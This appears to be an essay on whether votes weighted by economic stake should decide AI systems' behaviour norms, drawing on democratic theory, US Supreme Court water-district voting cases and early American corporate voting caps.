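# Should economic stake buy a say over how AI behaves? The plutocracy objection

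## The objection, the case for stake, and how to test them

Behaviour norms are the written rules and training choices that determine what an AI system will say, do and refuse. OpenAI publishes its norms in a Model Spec, Anthropic in a constitution for its Claude models, and Microsoft in a draft code of conduct. Staff at each company write the text. Some proposals would instead settle the norms by votes that depend on stake, meaning what a person has invested in or spends on the system. Stake can be shares, usage, or tokens, which are digital units that a blockchain project issues and people buy and sell. Stake-weighted voting gives each participant votes in proportion to their stake, as shareholders' meetings usually do. The plutocracy objection is that such voting wrongly lets wealth determine rules that bind everyone.

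### What the norms settle, and who writes them

The Model Spec that OpenAI published on 29 October 2026 includes a rule that GPT "should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise". The rule holds even when somebody describes the task as a simulation or a test, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If a user asks GPT to rehearse cancelling a supplier's contract, and GPT has a working email account, it has to assume that a real supplier will get the email. The supplier therefore has an interest in the rule, even though it may never have opened an account with OpenAI.

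In the same update, OpenAI moved a broader principle about controlling and communicating side effects from "root" level, which nobody outside the company can override, to "user" level, which a user can override with an explicit instruction. The move may change little in practice, since users already had a good deal of latitude. Still, it was OpenAI that decided how far a customer may waive caution on behalf of strangers.

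OpenAI publishes its process for such decisions. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and a group drawn from research, product, safety, legal and other departments approves the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of it. Outsiders can send feedback, and the company credits them with many changes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that with the October version the company again asked the public where they disagree. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within whatever room developers leave.

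Things are similar at Anthropic and Microsoft. One Anthropic employee, Amanda Askell, wrote most of *Claude's Constitution* (2026), with contributions from colleagues and several Claude models. The company treats the text as the final authority on its vision for Claude. Microsoft's 37-page draft code will guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The public can comment on much of this but has no vote.

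Even among competent writers, it matters who writes the norms. OpenAI's own staff argue that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on value judgments, and that making a model more intelligent does not settle which trade-offs it should make. In their example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to provide the plan, and it counts making the user justify the venture ethically first as a violation, because the company puts weight on intellectual freedom and on not judging the user. Plenty of reasonable people, including some who have lost someone to smoking, would strike that balance differently.

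### The objection in premises

Set out as an argument, the plutocracy objection runs like this:

1. Behaviour norms settle contested questions of value, and they seriously affect many people who have no stake in the system.
2. People whose interests a decision seriously affects should have a say in it, and if some get more say than others, the reason should lie in the interests at risk.
3. Stake-weighted voting gives people a say in proportion to stake, and gives no say to people without any.
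4. Stake follows wealth much more closely than it follows how far a norm affects a person's life.
5. Therefore stake-weighted voting lets wealthy people set norms for others without good reason, and it is the wrong way to set them.

A vote by shares or tokens excludes people who hold none by definition, but the objection's other claims are open to dispute. Whether a norm affects people without a stake is a factual question that depends on the norm. A rule about the tone of replies matters to hardly anyone except the user, while a rule about help with making bombs matters to everyone a bomb could hurt. How closely stake follows wealth depends on what counts as stake. Shares cost money, but usage can take time instead, and a student with a free account may use a chatbot more than a millionaire does. The claim about who should have a say is a moral one, and defenders of votes by stake mostly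 deny it, or accept it and interpret it in their own favour.

I will call a person whose life the system changes but who has no stake, and so no vote, an affected non-holder.

Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, describes an extreme case of this worry in *AGI and World Government* (2026). In its scenario, the first organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, improves it so quickly that nobody can catch up. That organisation must choose a constitution or model specification for its systems, and by default its governing board has the last word wherever the text is unclear. If the organisation is a private company, the chief executive may take over. If that doesn't happen, power rests with the largest shareholders, "who probably represent a small fraction of society". Forethought presents this as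 work in progress with weakly held conclusions, and the scenario depends on very fast and very concentrated progress. The objection also applies to more ordinary cases, such as a side-effects rule in an everyday product.

Forethought still favours unequal votes. It prefers a coalition of democratic countries whose votes are fixed and weighted. One reason is that one vote per country would give each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. So one can object to rule by shareholders and still want unequal votes, and the disagreement is then about what the weights should measure.

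### The case for stake

Defenders of stake first argue that the people with most to lose will decide most carefully. When a billion people have one vote each, a single voter has almost no chance of changing the result, and so has little reason to study a long model specification. Someone who holds five per cent of the votes and has a large part of their savings in the company has much more reason to study it.

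Investors also lose money when they get it wrong. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, customers leave, courts award damages, and the investment shrinks. A voter with nothing invested can back a rule because it sounds good and never face the consequences. Economists make a sharper version of this argument for shareholders, who are residual claimants, meaning they receive whatever is left after the company pays everyone it owes a fixed sum.

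Another argument for giving investors a say is that frontier AI is expensive, and people will fund less of it, or none, if they cannot influence it. This is a point about bargaining, so it would hold even if investors were poor judges of behaviour norms. But it only supports giving them as much influence as it takes to get their money. That may be well short of control, and may extend to budgets and the choice of managers but not to the content of the norms.

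The points about care and about mistakes also have the same weakness. They show that a large holder will think hard about how a rule affects their investment. But they give the holder equal reason to think about how it affects other people only if harming those people would lower the investment's value, through lawsuits, lost customers or new laws. Sometimes it would, but when it wouldn't, a holder can vote carefully and still ignore the harm.

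People made much the same argument about votes for Parliament in the autumn of 1647. After Parliament had defeated Charles I in the first English civil war, officers and soldiers of its army met at Putney, near London, to debate a new constitution. Henry Ireton, a senior officer and Oliver Cromwell's son-in-law, held that only men with a "permanent fixed interest" in the kingdom, meaning landowners and members of the trading corporations, should choose its lawmakers. He argued that men without such an interest could leave, and asked what would stop them, if they were the majority, from voting away everyone else's property. Colonel Thomas Rainborough replied that "the poorest he that is in England hath a life to live", and that no man is strictly bound to a government if he had no voice in putting himself under it. Edward Sexby, who spoke for the soldiers, added that thousands of them had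 risked their lives in the war despite having little property.

Sexby's remark is the most relevant to AI. Ireton had assumed that people who own nothing have nothing at risk, but the soldiers had a great deal at risk other than land.

Ireton's side prevailed for a long time. Miller points out in *Democracy and Morality* that classical liberals could accept that everyone has the same natural rights and still treat the right to vote as a different matter. In his account, liberalism took its present, more egalitarian form only when liberal societies became democratic in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

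### Three answers to who should have a say

Shareholder primacy is the view that a company's managers should serve its shareholders. Its best-known defence is an essay that the economist Milton Friedman published in the *New York Times Magazine* in 1970. He argued that managers are employees of the owners, and that their job is to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, a manager who spends the company's money on a social cause is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or workers and deciding how to spend the proceeds, without being elected to do either.

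Applied to behaviour norms, this means that shareholders, or managers on their behalf, choose the norms that pay best and leave the rest to legislators. It is a coherent division of labour as long as the legislators have done their part. Where the law does not yet cover what an AI system may say or do, the company's own document fills the space, and Friedman's complaint about unelected managers who make public policy can turn round and bite the shareholders. OpenAI for its part has made a public commitment that sits awkwardly with a strict reading of Friedman, which is to optimise the model's responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. (A Friedmanite could answer that trust is good for business.)

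Stakeholder theory gives a broader answer. The philosopher R. Edward Freeman, whose *Strategic Management* (1984) made the term standard, defines a stakeholder as any group or individual who can affect a company's activity or is affected by it. On this view, managers should attend to workers, customers, suppliers and neighbours as well as shareholders. That would include the supplier who gets the email and, at a stretch, the smoker.

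But it gives them attention, not a vote. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argue in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) that directors who are free to weigh everyone's interests still have strong reasons to favour shareholders, because shareholders elect them and their pay depends heavily on the share price. In a companion study with Kobi Kastiel, they examined more than a hundred private equity takeovers in American states whose laws expressly let directors consider other groups. The directors had bargained hard for shareholders and done well for executives and themselves, but had obtained very little for workers and other groups. Takeovers are a fair test, because a board that is selling the company has unusual power to write protections into the deal. The result is discouraging for affected people who hold no stake, since they lack even a worker's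 contract.

The remaining answer comes from theories of democratic legitimacy, which concern what gives anyone the right to make rules for other people. Marmor (2005) argues in *Authority, Equality and Democracy* that fairness is part of what makes political authority legitimate, and that fairness in politics requires an equal distribution of power. This leaves open who should get an equal share. A company's shareholders could have one vote each and the supplier would still have none. Democratic theorists offer two main principles for deciding whom to include.

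The all-affected principle is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute its appeal to its simplicity. However, the political theorist Robert Goodin argued in a 2007 article that we cannot identify the people a decision affects before they vote, because who is affected depends on what they choose and on which options reach the agenda. The safe course is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which comes close to including everyone everywhere. Goodin accepts this, and holds in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that in an ideal world there need be no limit on who gets the vote. This conclusion looks absurd for a parish council, but much less so for the norms of a model that people use in most countries.

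The all-subjected principle is that everyone whom a rule binds should have a say in it, which was roughly Rainborough's position at Putney. It gives a shorter list of voters and fits the ordinary idea that citizens should make the laws they must obey. But it is poorly suited to behaviour norms. A company trains its model to follow these norms, and they limit what developers and users can get the model to do, so they arguably bind developers and users. They do not bind the supplier or the people who will smoke the new company's cigarettes, so under this principle alone those people would have no vote, however badly the norm affected them. Even as a principle for states, it is hard to defend on its own. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct it as sympathetically as they can and still find serious difficulties. They suggest treating it as part of the all-affected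 principle, which has to supplement it in any case.

A defender of company control can reply that users who dislike a model's norms can switch to another. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that the value of this option depends on the group and the question. Leaving can stand in for a vote when the group is large and anonymous and the decision does not have to reflect people's interests in detail. Otherwise it conveys too little, because the company cannot tell from a cancelled subscription which of a hundred rules the customer minded. The option to leave also does nothing for people who never subscribed.

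### Votes weighted by interests at risk

Neither principle so far tells us how much say each person should get. The philosopher Brighouse and the economist Fleurbaey answer with the proportionality principle, under which a person's say should be proportional to how much the decision affects that person's interests. Equal votes are a special case. A national election affects everyone's interests to a roughly similar degree, so everyone gets one vote. When a town decides about its own streets, only the townspeople vote.

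*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) uses a small example to show the appeal of weighting votes by stake. Three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who favours it, and very slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, every proposal fails by two to one, and everyone loses the one they cared about most. If each person's vote on a proposal is weighted by how much it affects them, all three pass.

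Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general result. Let *I*(*x*) measure how well a person's interests fare under option *x*, and let *f* be a concave function, so that a gain to a badly-off person counts for more than an equal gain to a well-off one. When the group chooses between options *x* and *y*, give each person a voting weight equal to the size of the difference between *f*(*I*(*x*)) and *f*(*I*(*y*)). If everyone votes for the option that serves their own interests better, the winner is always the option with the higher total of *f*(*I*) across the group. This is because option *x* wins when its supporters' weights add up to more than its opponents' weights. Those weights are the supporters' gains and the opponents' losses, measured in *f*(*I*), so *x* wins exactly when total gains exceed total losses. Majorities therefore cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because the totals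 rank all the options on a single scale.

So there is a respectable democratic argument for unequal votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey list shareholder votes among the existing practices that follow their principle, and they think the old property franchise more or less rested on it, since its supporters believed that political decisions concerned only taxpayers. But they define the interests at risk in terms of human flourishing "rather than in narrow financial terms". A vote by shares fits the principle when shareholders are deciding the size of a dividend, for example, because the number of shares a person holds is then a decent measure of what that person has at risk. On the side-effects rule, the number of shares measures almost nothing of what the supplier has at risk. The word "stake" covers both the money someone has put in and the part of someone's life that depends on a decision, and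 the case for stake gets some of its force from this double meaning.

Wealth might still bring more influence, because a rich person has more property and investments, and therefore more interests that a decision could affect. Goodin and his colleague Ana Tanasoca worry about this. They would give every person the same fixed quantity of voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them, so somebody with property in both Australia and the United States could vote in both countries, with a fraction of a vote in each. Angell and Huseby think this equalises the wrong thing, because a person affected by many decisions would have less control over each of them. They answer the worry about wealth by arguing that having more money at risk does not necessarily mean having a stronger interest. A billionaire may stand to lose a fortune on one of many investments while a small group of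 poor people stands to lose a site on which their way of life depends, and the poor people's interest may well be stronger. They concede that some rich people would sometimes have more influence than some poor people.

Angell and Huseby also disagree with Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who are willing to give extra weight, when measuring interests, to people whom society already treats unjustly. Angell and Huseby object that the designers of the vote would then be imposing one theory of justice on voters who have not agreed to it. I doubt this dispute matters much for AI norms, since neither side would hand out votes by wealth.

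The proportionality principle has a more practical difficulty, which is that no register records people's flourishing the way one records their tokens or shares. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that their principle is a guideline, not a ready-made method. They think the relative size of people's interests is often roughly known, and that the purpose of voting is to find out which options serve those interests. That may be true for streets and schools. But for a rule about how an AI system handles side effects or tobacco, somebody would have to estimate the interests of millions of strangers, which would give them a good deal of power. The best argument for voting by stake may be that money is so easy to count.

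### A rule that pays its owners

The two kinds of weight can differ. Suppose a company can adopt a behaviour norm that earns it 1 billion dollars but costs each of 1 billion people, including its shareholders, 10 dollars. This might happen because the model now steers them towards slightly worse purchases. The total loss is 10 billion dollars, ten times the profit.

A shareholder gains on balance if their part of the 1 billion dollar profit is more than 10 dollars, which means owning more than one hundred-millionth of the shares. At a company worth 1 trillion dollars, that is only 10,000 dollars' worth of stock. Fewer than 100 million people can each own more than that, since their holdings cannot add up to more than the whole company, so at least nine people in ten lose. If the shareholders who gain own most of the shares and vote in their own interest, the norm passes.

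Now spread the shares equally over the billion. Each person gains 1 dollar and loses 10, and everyone votes no.

With a profit *P* and a loss of *h* for each of *n* people, a person who holds a fraction *s* of the shares gains when *sP* is greater than *h*. The group as a whole gains when *P* is greater than *nh*. The two conditions match only when *s* equals 1/*n*, an equal share. The more someone's share exceeds 1/*n*, the more harm to everyone they can profitably vote for.

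Other ways of voting go wrong too. In the table, 1,000 people own the whole company in equal parts, and the harm varies. The table assumes that people vote for their own financial interest and that those who neither gain nor lose don't vote.

| What the norm costs | Votes by shares | One person, one vote | Votes weighted by dollars gained or lost | One person, one vote, if everyone held an equal share |
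|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars to each of 1 billion people | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 10 cents to each of 1 billion people | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 10,000 dollars to each of 1 million people | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

When the harm is 10 cents a head, the total loss is only 100 million dollars against a profit of 1 billion. The company could compensate everybody and keep most of the money, yet a vote by head rejects the norm. The owners are right about the total in this case, and a defender of stake has a fair point against simple majorities. When the harm falls on 1 million people at 10,000 dollars each, the total is again ten times the profit, and equal shareholding gives no protection because 999 million people gain a dollar apiece and outvote the million who lose heavily. Only votes weighted by gains and losses give the right result every time, because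 I have assumed that somebody knows everyone's gains and losses to the cent.

Dollars are also a crude measure. Ten dollars buys one person lunch and another several days' food, so Brighouse and Fleurbaey put their function *f* into the weights. With *f* included, the norm that costs 10 dollars a head looks even worse if the people who pay are poor, and the one that costs 10 cents might fail after all.

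The example leaves out everything that might restrain the owners. They may have consciences. Regulators may fine the company, customers may leave, or a founding document may forbid the norm whatever the vote. Whether stake-weighted voting does the damage that the objection predicts therefore depends on particulars, and four questions bring most of them out:

1. Who votes, and what does it cost to get a vote? A share that anyone can buy for a few dollars differs from a seat that only a founder can hold.
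2. Whom do the rules bind? Sometimes the voters bind only themselves, and then the objection has little to work on.
3. Who bears the costs? These may be people whom the rules do not bind, like the supplier with the email, and they may be many people who lose a little or a few who lose a great deal.
4. What protects people without a stake? It could be a court, a regulator, a cap on large holders' votes, a second majority counted by head, a real chance to leave, or nothing.

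## A water district where land decided the vote

Tulare Lake, in California's San Joaquin Valley, is dry in most years, and farmers grow crops on its bed. In a very wet year, four rivers can flood much of it. The Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District, the public body that supplies these farms with water, gave landowners votes in proportion to the value of their land. In 1973, the United States Supreme Court heard a dispute over that rule and had to decide when a government may tie votes to property.

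According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973), the district covered 193,000 acres and had 77 residents, 18 of them children. Most of the residents worked for one of four corporations, which farmed 85 per cent of the land. Only landowners, including companies, could vote for directors, so residents and tenant farmers who owned no land had no vote. Landowners did not have to live in the district, and they had one vote for every $100, or part of $100, of their land's assessed value. The largest owner, the J. G. Boswell Company, had 37,825 votes.

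Salyer Land Company, one of the four big operators, farmed about 28,000 acres in the district. It sued alongside others, including a man with a half share in 65 acres and Lawrence Ellison, a resident in his sixties who followed water matters closely and owned no farmland. They relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids American states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. In 1964 the Court had held that this clause requires every vote for a state legislature to count equally, and it had since extended the rule to a county and a college district.

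### The two conditions

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for six of the nine judges, held that a body can fall outside the one-person-one-vote rule if it has a special limited purpose and its activities disproportionately affect the group with the votes, here landowners.

Tulare met the first because it did little except store and deliver water for farming. It could force owners to sell it land and could issue bonds, but it ran no schools, roads, police or buses, and there were no towns in its territory.

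On the second condition, Rehnquist put most weight on who paid. The district charged the cost of each project to the land in proportion to the benefit each tract received. Its fourth project, which built two channels to the California Aqueduct, cost about 2.5 million dollars, or 13.26 dollars an acre. Three small owners with less than four acres between them had one vote each and paid 46 dollars in total. Boswell had 37,825 votes and paid 817,685 dollars. The company therefore paid more per vote, nearly 22 dollars compared with about 15 for the small owners.

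The proportion mattered because an owner at Tulare who voted for a wasteful project, unlike the shareholders in the earlier example, paid for the waste at the same rate per acre as every other owner. The arrangement came close to the proportionality principle among landowners and on the price of water.

Once the district had met both conditions, its voting rule only had to be reasonable, which is an easy standard to meet. Rehnquist thought California could reasonably have expected large owners to stay out of a district they did not control, since their land was security for its charges. This is the bargaining argument for giving investors a say, and it had some force here because the state needed their land to finance the district. Tenants could ask for the landlord's vote when they negotiated a lease. Giving short-term tenants their own votes might have backfired, because a large owner could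 have leased land to loyal employees to gain their votes.

Rehnquist conceded that the district's decisions might affect residents, but he thought that counting everyone affected would include too many people. The charges raise farmers' costs, farmers pass them on, and so shoppers in distant cities are "affected" as well. Goodin makes much the same observation but concludes that nearly everyone should have a vote, whereas Rehnquist concluded that the state could limit the vote to the people who paid. Neither conclusion reflects much of the difference between a shopper who might pay slightly more for vegetables and Ellison, who might lose his house.

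### A stockbroker and a gas bill

Four years earlier the U.S. Supreme Court had twice refused to let states limit a vote to people with a financial interest. The first case came from a New York school district where only parents of pupils, people who owned or leased taxable property, and their spouses could vote. A 31-year-old stockbroker who lived with his parents sued, and the Court ruled for him in *Kramer v. Union Free School District No. 15* (1969).

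New York's defence resembled the argument that people with money at risk decide more carefully. The state argued that school affairs were complicated and that people with a tax bill or a child at school would take the trouble to understand them. The Court found that the rule poorly identified the people who were "primarily interested", and it did not decide whether a state may ever reserve a vote for them. Its standard required everyone excluded to be substantially less interested or affected than the people included. But the stockbroker paid state and federal taxes, took an interest in the schools and could not vote, while an unemployed young man who paid no such taxes and had no interest in schools could vote if he rented a flat in the district.

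Justice Potter Stewart dissented. He argued that any rule about who may vote is imperfect, and that a commuter from New Jersey may care deeply about an election in New York City without anyone thinking he should vote in it. That is a fair point about voting rules in general, but it is less persuasive for a rule that excludes a resident from decisions on his own town's schools because he hasn't moved out of his parents' house.

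The second case concerned the city of Houma, Louisiana, which wanted to borrow 10 million dollars to expand its gas, water and electricity systems. Only property taxpayers could vote on the bonds. Counsel told the U.S. Supreme Court that this meant 4,680 of the city's 11,606 registered voters, and that they had approved the plan by 1,828 votes to 896. The Court struck down the restriction in *Cipriano v. City of Houma* (1969). Everyone in the city used the utilities and paid the bills, and that income, not property tax, would repay the bonds. A tenant might reasonably have preferred lower rates to a larger system.

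As a safeguard, Louisiana required a bond issue to win a majority of the property taxpayers who voted, and those in favour also had to own a majority of the property held by everyone who voted. Houma's bonds met both requirements. The safeguard could protect a small owner from a large one, but it did nothing for the 6,926 voters who were excluded because they paid no property tax.

California had a similar rule, and Rehnquist cited it in the district's favour. The Tulare district could adopt a project only with a majority of the votes, counted by land value, and a majority of the voters. (The satellite consortium Intelsat had a version of this double majority for states.) Each owner marked a separate ballot for each count, and in the count by head the owner of a 10-dollar plot was equal to Boswell. The 189 smallest owners held only 2.34 per cent of the land but were a majority by head, so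 together they could block any project. They could not block the choice of directors, or what the directors did between projects.

### The flood of 1969

Justice William O. Douglas, joined by two colleagues, focused his dissent in *Salyer* on one of those decisions. In 1952, with a flood coming, the directors had unanimously told the people who controlled Buena Vista Lake, to the south, to fill it with Kern River water before letting any through to Tulare. By the next great flood, in 1969, Boswell had a long lease on farmland in the Buena Vista lake bed, and flooding it would have interfered with the next season's crops. Smaller districts nearby asked the Tulare board to act as it had in 1952. The board voted six to four to set aside a motion to do so.

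Water covered 88,000 of the district's 193,000 acres. At its crest, it stood 15½ feet above the level of Ellison's house, and only a levee kept the house dry.

According to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court hearing, Salyer's lawyer said that all six directors in the majority were Boswell shareholders or employees, and that Boswell's lawyer had disclosed this at the meeting and told them they could vote. He estimated that a fifth of the water that reached Tulare should have been in Buena Vista. The district's lawyer answered that the request had really been for a lawsuit. He said the district's counsel had advised that suing was beyond its powers, and that losing could have cost it millions. He also disputed that anyone had a right to flood Buena Vista. He said most residents lived on high ground and the other eleven lived in company houses at the bottom of the basin, where the companies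 ran a calculated risk. One of the justices replied, "I suppose their life is their own, at least."

So it is uncertain whether a second notice would have kept the water out, or whether the board could lawfully have done much more. But Boswell's interests and the residents' could differ sharply on this decision, and only Boswell's counted in choosing the board. The company also had nearly a third of the district's land, so it had its own reasons to keep the basin dry. Voters with a large stake are careful about it, but they often have other stakes as well, and the voting formula did not account for Boswell's interest in the other lake.

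Allocating votes in proportion to land still gave Boswell a disproportionate share of power. The district had eleven divisions with one director each, and Boswell's votes decided six of them, so it had 55 per cent of the board with 32 per cent of the acreage. California law called for an election every two years, but the district had held no regular one since 1947. In 1967 its president told a state commission that he was not worried about a special election that Salyer and others had forced, because people with enough votes to re-elect the same directors controlled all eleven divisions. Douglas wrote that Boswell was "permanently in the saddle". The lower court did order the district to redraw its divisions so that each held the same value of land, which Salyer's lawyer described as "one dollar, one vote".

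Residents without a vote could still go to court. Salyer's lawyer thought a family whose house had washed away could have sued for damages, although his own suit to remove the six directors had failed.

Douglas wanted every resident, landowner and tenant to have an equal vote, whatever the size of their holding. This makes good sense for flood control but is harder to defend for a project that would cost Boswell $817,685. It also might not have freed the district from corporate control, because by the district's count a single company, Westlake Farms, employed 66 of the 77 residents (a figure that must include some children). Both opinions go wrong by seeking one electorate for the whole district, since the people with the most to lose from a water charge were not those with the most to lose from a broken levee.

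### Electricity for half of Arizona

*Sayler Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1974), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, judged that the Court had reached the right result but warned that applying the same method superficially could leave voters with too little protection in later cases. The next big case, over the Salt River Project in Arizona, tested that warning. Farmers had started the project to irrigate their land, and in 1937 it became a public district, mainly so that it could borrow through tax-exempt bonds. State law at first required such districts to give each landowner an equal vote. Many of the farmers resisted, so the legislature changed the law to allow votes by the acre.

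By the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Ball v. James* in 1981, the district's territory included much of Phoenix and almost half the state's population. The district sold electricity to about 240,000 customers, and those sales provided 98 per cent of its operating income of about 450 million dollars. Residents who owned no land, or less than an acre, had sued for an equal vote.

They lost by five votes to four. Stewart, who had dissented in *Kramer*, wrote for the majority that the district still had a narrow purpose. It could not levy sales taxes or pass laws about how citizens behave, and both sides had agreed that its electricity business was incidental to storing and delivering water. However many customers the district had, their relationship with it was "essentially that between consumers and a business enterprise from which they buy". Their payments did not make them investors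 because, unlike the landowners, they had neither put up capital nor pledged their property for the district's debts. Stewart framed the second condition as whether the district's work affected landowners disproportionately more than the people who wanted a vote.

Justice Byron White had sided with the landowners in *Salyer* but thought the facts at Salt River supported the opposite result. The landowners at Tulare had paid for their own water, while electricity customers paid for most of the water at Salt River. Over ten years, power revenues had covered about 83 per cent of the cost of the water system, and in 1974 water brought in 2.6 million dollars against a shortfall of around 14 million. White called this a free ride for the irrigators. Customers could not easily object to the price, because the state commission that set private utilities' rates had no authority over the district.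 Stewart answered that the subsidy took about the same share of power revenue as a comparable private utility pays its shareholders in dividends. This comparison treats the landowners as residual claimants, which may well be accurate, but it does not explain why customers of a public monopoly should have no say in the size of the dividend.

Justice Lewis Powell, who joined the majority, relied on a different protection, the state legislature. Everyone in Arizona could vote for it, and it could change the district's rules whenever it liked. It had recently added four board seats for which each landowner had one vote, regardless of acreage. White replied that states also create and control city councils, and nobody thinks this excuses a city from holding equal elections.

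Forty-five years on, only landowners can vote, and acreage still decides most seats, according to Axios' *Clean energy team prevails in SRP board election* (2026). The at-large board seats are decided by one vote per landowner, according to the Arizona Capitol Times. The main issues in the April 2026 election were rising household bills and how to power new data centres, as the Associated Press (2026) reported, and it drew a record 36,000 voters, nearly five times the turnout of 2024. Supporters of renewable energy won an 8–6 majority on the board, according to E&E News' *Turning Point turbocharged this Arizona utility race*, which shows that a board can change even under acreage voting.

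Voting by acre may still have changed who leads the district. *Acres flipped the only races Clean Energy lost* (2026), from the campaign site Not Our Water, points out that the renewable slate won both at-large seats counted by head and lost the presidency and vice-presidency, which were counted by acre. The candidates were different, so this is not a clean comparison. Powell's safeguard has given small owners more weight, but tenants who pay the same electricity bills could not vote under either count.

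### Two kinds of AI system

This law does not bind AI companies. The Fourteenth Amendment restrains governments, and White noted in *Ball* that the Court had already held that it did not apply to a privately owned utility. Applying the two conditions to AI is an analogy, and no court would enforce the result. The conditions still help separate decisions where voting by stake is fair from those where it is not.

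Suppose a dozen paper mills pay for a model that schedules maintenance on their machines. Each mill pays and votes in proportion to the number of machines it connects, and benefits in about the same proportion. The purpose is narrow and the costs and benefits fall on the voters, so the arrangement resembles the Tulare district at its most defensible. If the largest mill outvotes the others on which machines to service first, outsiders have little reason to complain. The small mills might want a second count in which each mill has one vote, like the count by head that California's small landowners had.

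Now suppose the model also schedules repairs to the equipment that cleans the mills' waste water, and the mills vote to let it postpone those repairs in busy months. People who live downstream are then in Ellison's position, and a second count among the mills would not help them. A system with a purpose this limited can still produce decisions with wide effects, so it makes more sense to apply the conditions to each decision than to certify the whole system once.

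A general-purpose model fails the first condition as Rehnquist stated it. The same system may explain a diagnosis, help a child with algebra and send email from a company's account, a much broader range of uses than storing water for farms. It does little better on the second condition, because its mistakes also affect outsiders like the supplier.

A company could make a better case from *Ball* by arguing that its users are customers who have put up no capital and can usually take their business elsewhere more easily than a household in Phoenix could. It could add that the norms restrict software and don't make laws for citizens. Some of this is right, and it would justify leaving many product decisions to the owners.

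But the majority in *Ball* relied on the agreed point that electricity was secondary to irrigation, whereas selling the model's services is an AI company's main business. Electricity is also much the same whoever sits on the board, but a vote on behaviour norms changes what the customer gets, including which questions the model will answer and how. People who never bought anything would have to rely on something like Powell's safeguard, a legislature that can step in. That protects them only if they can vote for that legislature or their own legislature has power over the company, and many people affected by a widely used model live in other countries.

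The same company also takes decisions that look like Tulare's water charges, such as how to finance a data centre. Shareholders could vote by stake on those and leave the side-effects rule to a different body. Somebody would then have to decide which body handles which decisions, and the shareholders should probably not do it alone. A rule that makes the model check with a person before it sends an email uses computing time and may lose some sales, so a board that wanted to keep control of the rule could describe it as a budget matter, much as the Salt River district's lawyers described 98 per cent of its income as incidental.

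## Early corporations that limited the votes of large shareholders

The J. G. Boswell Company had 37,825 votes at Tulare because the district did not limit how many votes a large owner could cast. Many American corporations of the early nineteenth century did limit large shareholders' votes. Some capped the number of votes any one shareholder could have. Others used graduated voting, in which each further share adds a smaller fraction of a vote, and a few gave every shareholder one vote regardless of holding. The historian Colleen Dunlavy drew attention to these rules in 2004, surprising many scholars of corporate law, who had assumed that votes were always proportional to shares.

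### Thirty votes at the Bank of the United States

In 1791, Congress gave the first Bank of the United States a charter under which larger shareholders got fewer votes per share. Shares cost 400 dollars each. One or two shares carried one vote, and a shareholder got another vote for every two additional shares up to ten, every four up to 30, every six up to 60, every eight up to 100, and every ten after that. No shareholder could have more than 30 votes.

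| Shares held | Price paid | Votes under the charter | Votes under one share, one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 dollars | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 4,000 dollars | 5 | 10 |
| 30 | 12,000 dollars | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 40,000 dollars | 20 | 100 |
| 200 | 80,000 dollars | 30 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 400,000 dollars | 30 | 1,000 |

Someone with 1,000 shares owned 500 times as much of the bank as someone with two shares, but had only 30 times as many votes. Shares beyond the 200th carried no additional votes.

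Alexander Hamilton, the Treasury Secretary who designed the bank, had told Congress in 1790 that one vote per share would make it too easy for a few large stockholders to combine and monopolise the bank's power and benefits. He thought one vote per stockholder would give large stockholders less weight than they could reasonably expect. He wanted a "prudent mean" between the two, a phrase that Temple Law School's *A Long View of Shareholder Power* uses for the voting caps that many corporations adopted.

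Hamilton may have worried that a clique in control of a bank might cheat the smaller shareholders of their profits, or that it might keep the loans for itself and deny its competitors credit. Historians disagree about which danger the voting limits mainly addressed.

### Shareholders who paid the tolls

*A New View of Shareholder Voting in the Nineteenth Century* (Pargendler and Hansmann, 2013) argues that the limits protected shareholders as customers. When the government did not build a road or a bridge, local farmers, merchants and landowners bought shares in a company that would. They often had little hope of a good dividend, but they needed the road or bridge. There might be no other for miles, so whoever controlled the company could charge as much as people would pay.

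Suppose 100 farmers own one share each in a toll bridge and cross it equally often. A higher toll would bring in another $1,000 a year. Each farmer would pay $10 more in tolls, get the $10 back as a dividend, and give up trips that were no longer worth the toll, so they all vote against it. Then an investor who never uses the bridge buys out 51 of them. The investor would gain $510 a year from the higher toll. With one vote per share, the investor wins by 51 to 49. If no holder can cast more than ten votes, the toll increase fails by 49 to 10.

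A competitor could be a worse owner than an investor. A grain merchant who controlled the only canal could raise the charges on everyone else's grain.

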